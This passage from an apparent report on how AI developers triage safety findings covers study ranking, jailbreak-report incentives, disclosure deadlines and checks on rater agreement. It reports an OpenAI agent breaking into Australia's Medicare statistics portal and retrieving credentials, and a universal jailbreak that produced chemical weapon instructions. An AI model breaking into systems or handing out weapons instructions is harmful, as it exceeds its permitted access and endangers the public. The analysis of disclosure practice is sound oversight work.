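The developer does better by starting with the misuse study, which is cheap and will probably settle the matter, even though the uplift study ranks higher on value minus cost, at $11.5 million against $10 million. For independent studies like these, the rule is to divide each study's cost by the probability that it will settle the matter and begin with the lowest result. The result is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for misuse and 2 / 0.9 = 2.2 for uplift. If the deadline is close, running both at once may be worth the extra money.

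Publishing a test's questions can also spoil later tests. ISED warns that the questions may end up in later models' training data, which would make a high score meaningless. An evaluator who plans to compare this year's model with next year's should therefore keep some questions private.

### Reasons and review dates

For each finding, the team should record in a few lines the estimates, the threshold, the action, who chose it and what evidence would change the choice. A manager can test the record by giving it to a colleague who was not at the meeting and seeing whether the colleague chooses the same action. If not, the written reasons were probably not the real ones, or the team left something out.

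Each finding that the team leaves alone also needs a review date. Some need a trigger for an earlier review, such as a new model, a cheaper safeguard or the first report of misuse, because any of these could reverse the decision. The team can easily count overdue reviews, and it can learn from completed ones. Reviews are probably too frequent if none of them ever changes a decision, and the team is waiting too long if most of them do.

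### The interests of whoever ranks

The estimates can be dishonest as well as uncertain, because the people who supply them often gain from a high or a low rating. An outside researcher may receive a larger bounty or more credit for a severe jailbreak, and an internal safety team may get more staff if its findings look alarming. The June dispute over Fable 5 began with a report that seemed much less serious once testers had tried the same requests on weaker models.

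Developers have the opposite incentive. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the testing organisation FAR.AI described how developers grade jailbreak reports against rubrics that the reporters cannot see. A report that one developer places in its top category may barely interest another. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They may also fear that a written record of a danger would help someone sue them for negligence.

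In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both men report jailbreaks themselves, so this is only one side's account. A single unanswered email does not prove that the company ignored the problem, but a reporter who gets no rating or reasons has nothing to appeal.

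The channel a report goes through also affects how soon anyone looks at it. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* sets a target of three business days for acknowledging reports of security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks and sends them to other channels. Two equally important reports can therefore end up in different queues before anyone has rated either.

### The late notice about Medicare

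The most serious of the four Australian cases shows that a finding can wait even when notifying someone would take little effort. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
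| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, sees the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

Almost eight weeks passed before OpenAI documented the break-in. This part of the delay was a monitoring failure, and no triage scheme could have shortened it because there was no finding to rank. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. After that, the email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

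According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The extra weeks did not make the account reliable, because the email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and OpenAI's statement later that month said the model had retrieved some. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the break-in.

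OpenAI found no sign that the model had accessed anyone's medical records, so a ranking by harm already done might have placed the incident fairly low. But the reason to notify the agency was that it could not close the hole until it knew about it. Suppose an unnecessary warning would cost the agency $50,000 in staff time, and an attacker who found the same hole could cause $10 million of harm. The warning is then worth sending if the chance of an attacker exploiting the hole during the wait is above 0.5%. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

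Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government within days, though this was easy for a competitor to claim.

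### What the remedies cost

Deadlines are the most direct remedy for delay. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published six days after the email to Services Australia, introduced a process for public disclosure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case, which then joins one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations will take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no deadline for them.

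That third track will generally take complex cases involving third parties, such as the Medicare break-in. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but the framework does not require it to. A deadline for warning the affected organisation, counted from the day the developer learns of the problem, would close this gap. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), the EU code that OpenAI signed also leaves a gap, because its reporting deadlines do not cover events like an earlier incident involving a German wiki.

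Deadlines cause some mistakes because staff have to write before they know everything. They also give staff a reason to choose the slowest track, so a manager should ask why if the share of cases under "larger investigation" rises after the deadlines begin.

OpenAI's rule for choosing what to publish first gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Other developers will probably learn most from these. But the tenth instance of a familiar failure could do more harm than the first instance of a new one, so the company needs a separate ranking by severity to decide what to repair first.

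Independent rating addresses biased estimates more directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior leaders would have to approve any override, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a clearinghouse to grade reports about every developer's models, much as CERT/CC coordinates reports of software flaws. Such reviews take time and expose dangerous details to more people. A reviewer who depends on developers for future contracts may also become lenient.

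The developer can save money by paying for independent estimates only when a dispute could change the action. The safeguard against finding A is worth buying if the likelihood is above 10%. If the reporter estimates 80% and the laboratory 20%, the developer can fix the jailbreak without settling the dispute. If the laboratory instead estimates 5%, an independent estimate is worth paying for.

Blind double rating takes less time. Two people rate the same finding without seeing each other's answers or knowing who reported it. For the 18 findings that need estimates, this would add four and a half hours. Double-rating only a random third of them would add an hour and a half and still reveal large disagreements. Blinding works less well when a report's style or subject reveals its author, and two raters who work for the same laboratory may share its bias.

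Publishing the reasons lets outsiders catch a weak argument, but it can also help attackers. An attacker who knows which jailbreaks a developer considers unimportant knows which ones will stay open. A developer could instead send the full reasons to a government institute and publish only the rating, the action and the time taken. The legal risk remains, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want a candid record of why the company left a danger alone.

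### Checking the rankings

A team can measure agreement between raters within weeks, but a simple percentage may overstate it. Suppose two raters each call 90% of findings "low". Even if they assigned those ratings at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so actual agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team should also check whether raters agree on the action to take, though agreement doesn't show that they are right.

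A stronger check is to look for harm among the findings the team ranked low. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) does something similar for software by comparing the risk of the vulnerabilities a patching policy selects with the risk of those it leaves. A negative result means the policy left the riskier ones unpatched. The best policy compared had a risk reduction of 26.8%. Selecting more vulnerabilities did not always help, and one policy scored worse than a narrower one even though it selected everything the narrower one did.

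An AI developer cannot copy this comparison exactly, because it fixes the findings it ranks highest and so never sees what harm they would have caused. Serious harm is also rare. If 60 low-ranked findings cause no harm in a year, the true rate of harm could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. That result would be useful evidence about ordinary errors, but not about rare disasters.

The developer can learn more quickly by investigating a random sample of low-ranked findings in full. If a fifth of them deserved a higher rank, a sample of five would have a 67% chance of including at least one, and a sample of ten an 89% chance. The sample has to be random because people tend to pick findings whose rank they already doubt.

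The last check is whether studies changed any decisions. Before each study, the team writes down what it would do without the result, and afterwards compares this with what it did. A low rate of change is not necessarily a failure. The careful study of finding B would raise an alarm only 11.6% of the time, so ten studies like it would have a 29% chance of changing nothing. Forty such studies would have a less than 1% chance of changing nothing, so if that happened, the team should suspect that it had overestimated what the studies could do or was ignoring their results.

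AI developers have published far more about how they rate findings than about how well the ratings work. BenchRisk, which rates the flaws of benchmarks, does report how often five reviewers agreed, but agreement is only the first of the three checks. OpenAI has procedures for determining the severity of safety incidents and may hold a retrospective "if needed", but this would examine one incident rather than the ranking of many. It is unclear whether any developer has published a comparison of its rankings with later harms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose statistics on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks in each model. These would make such a comparison easier if they included each finding's original rating as well as its final one.
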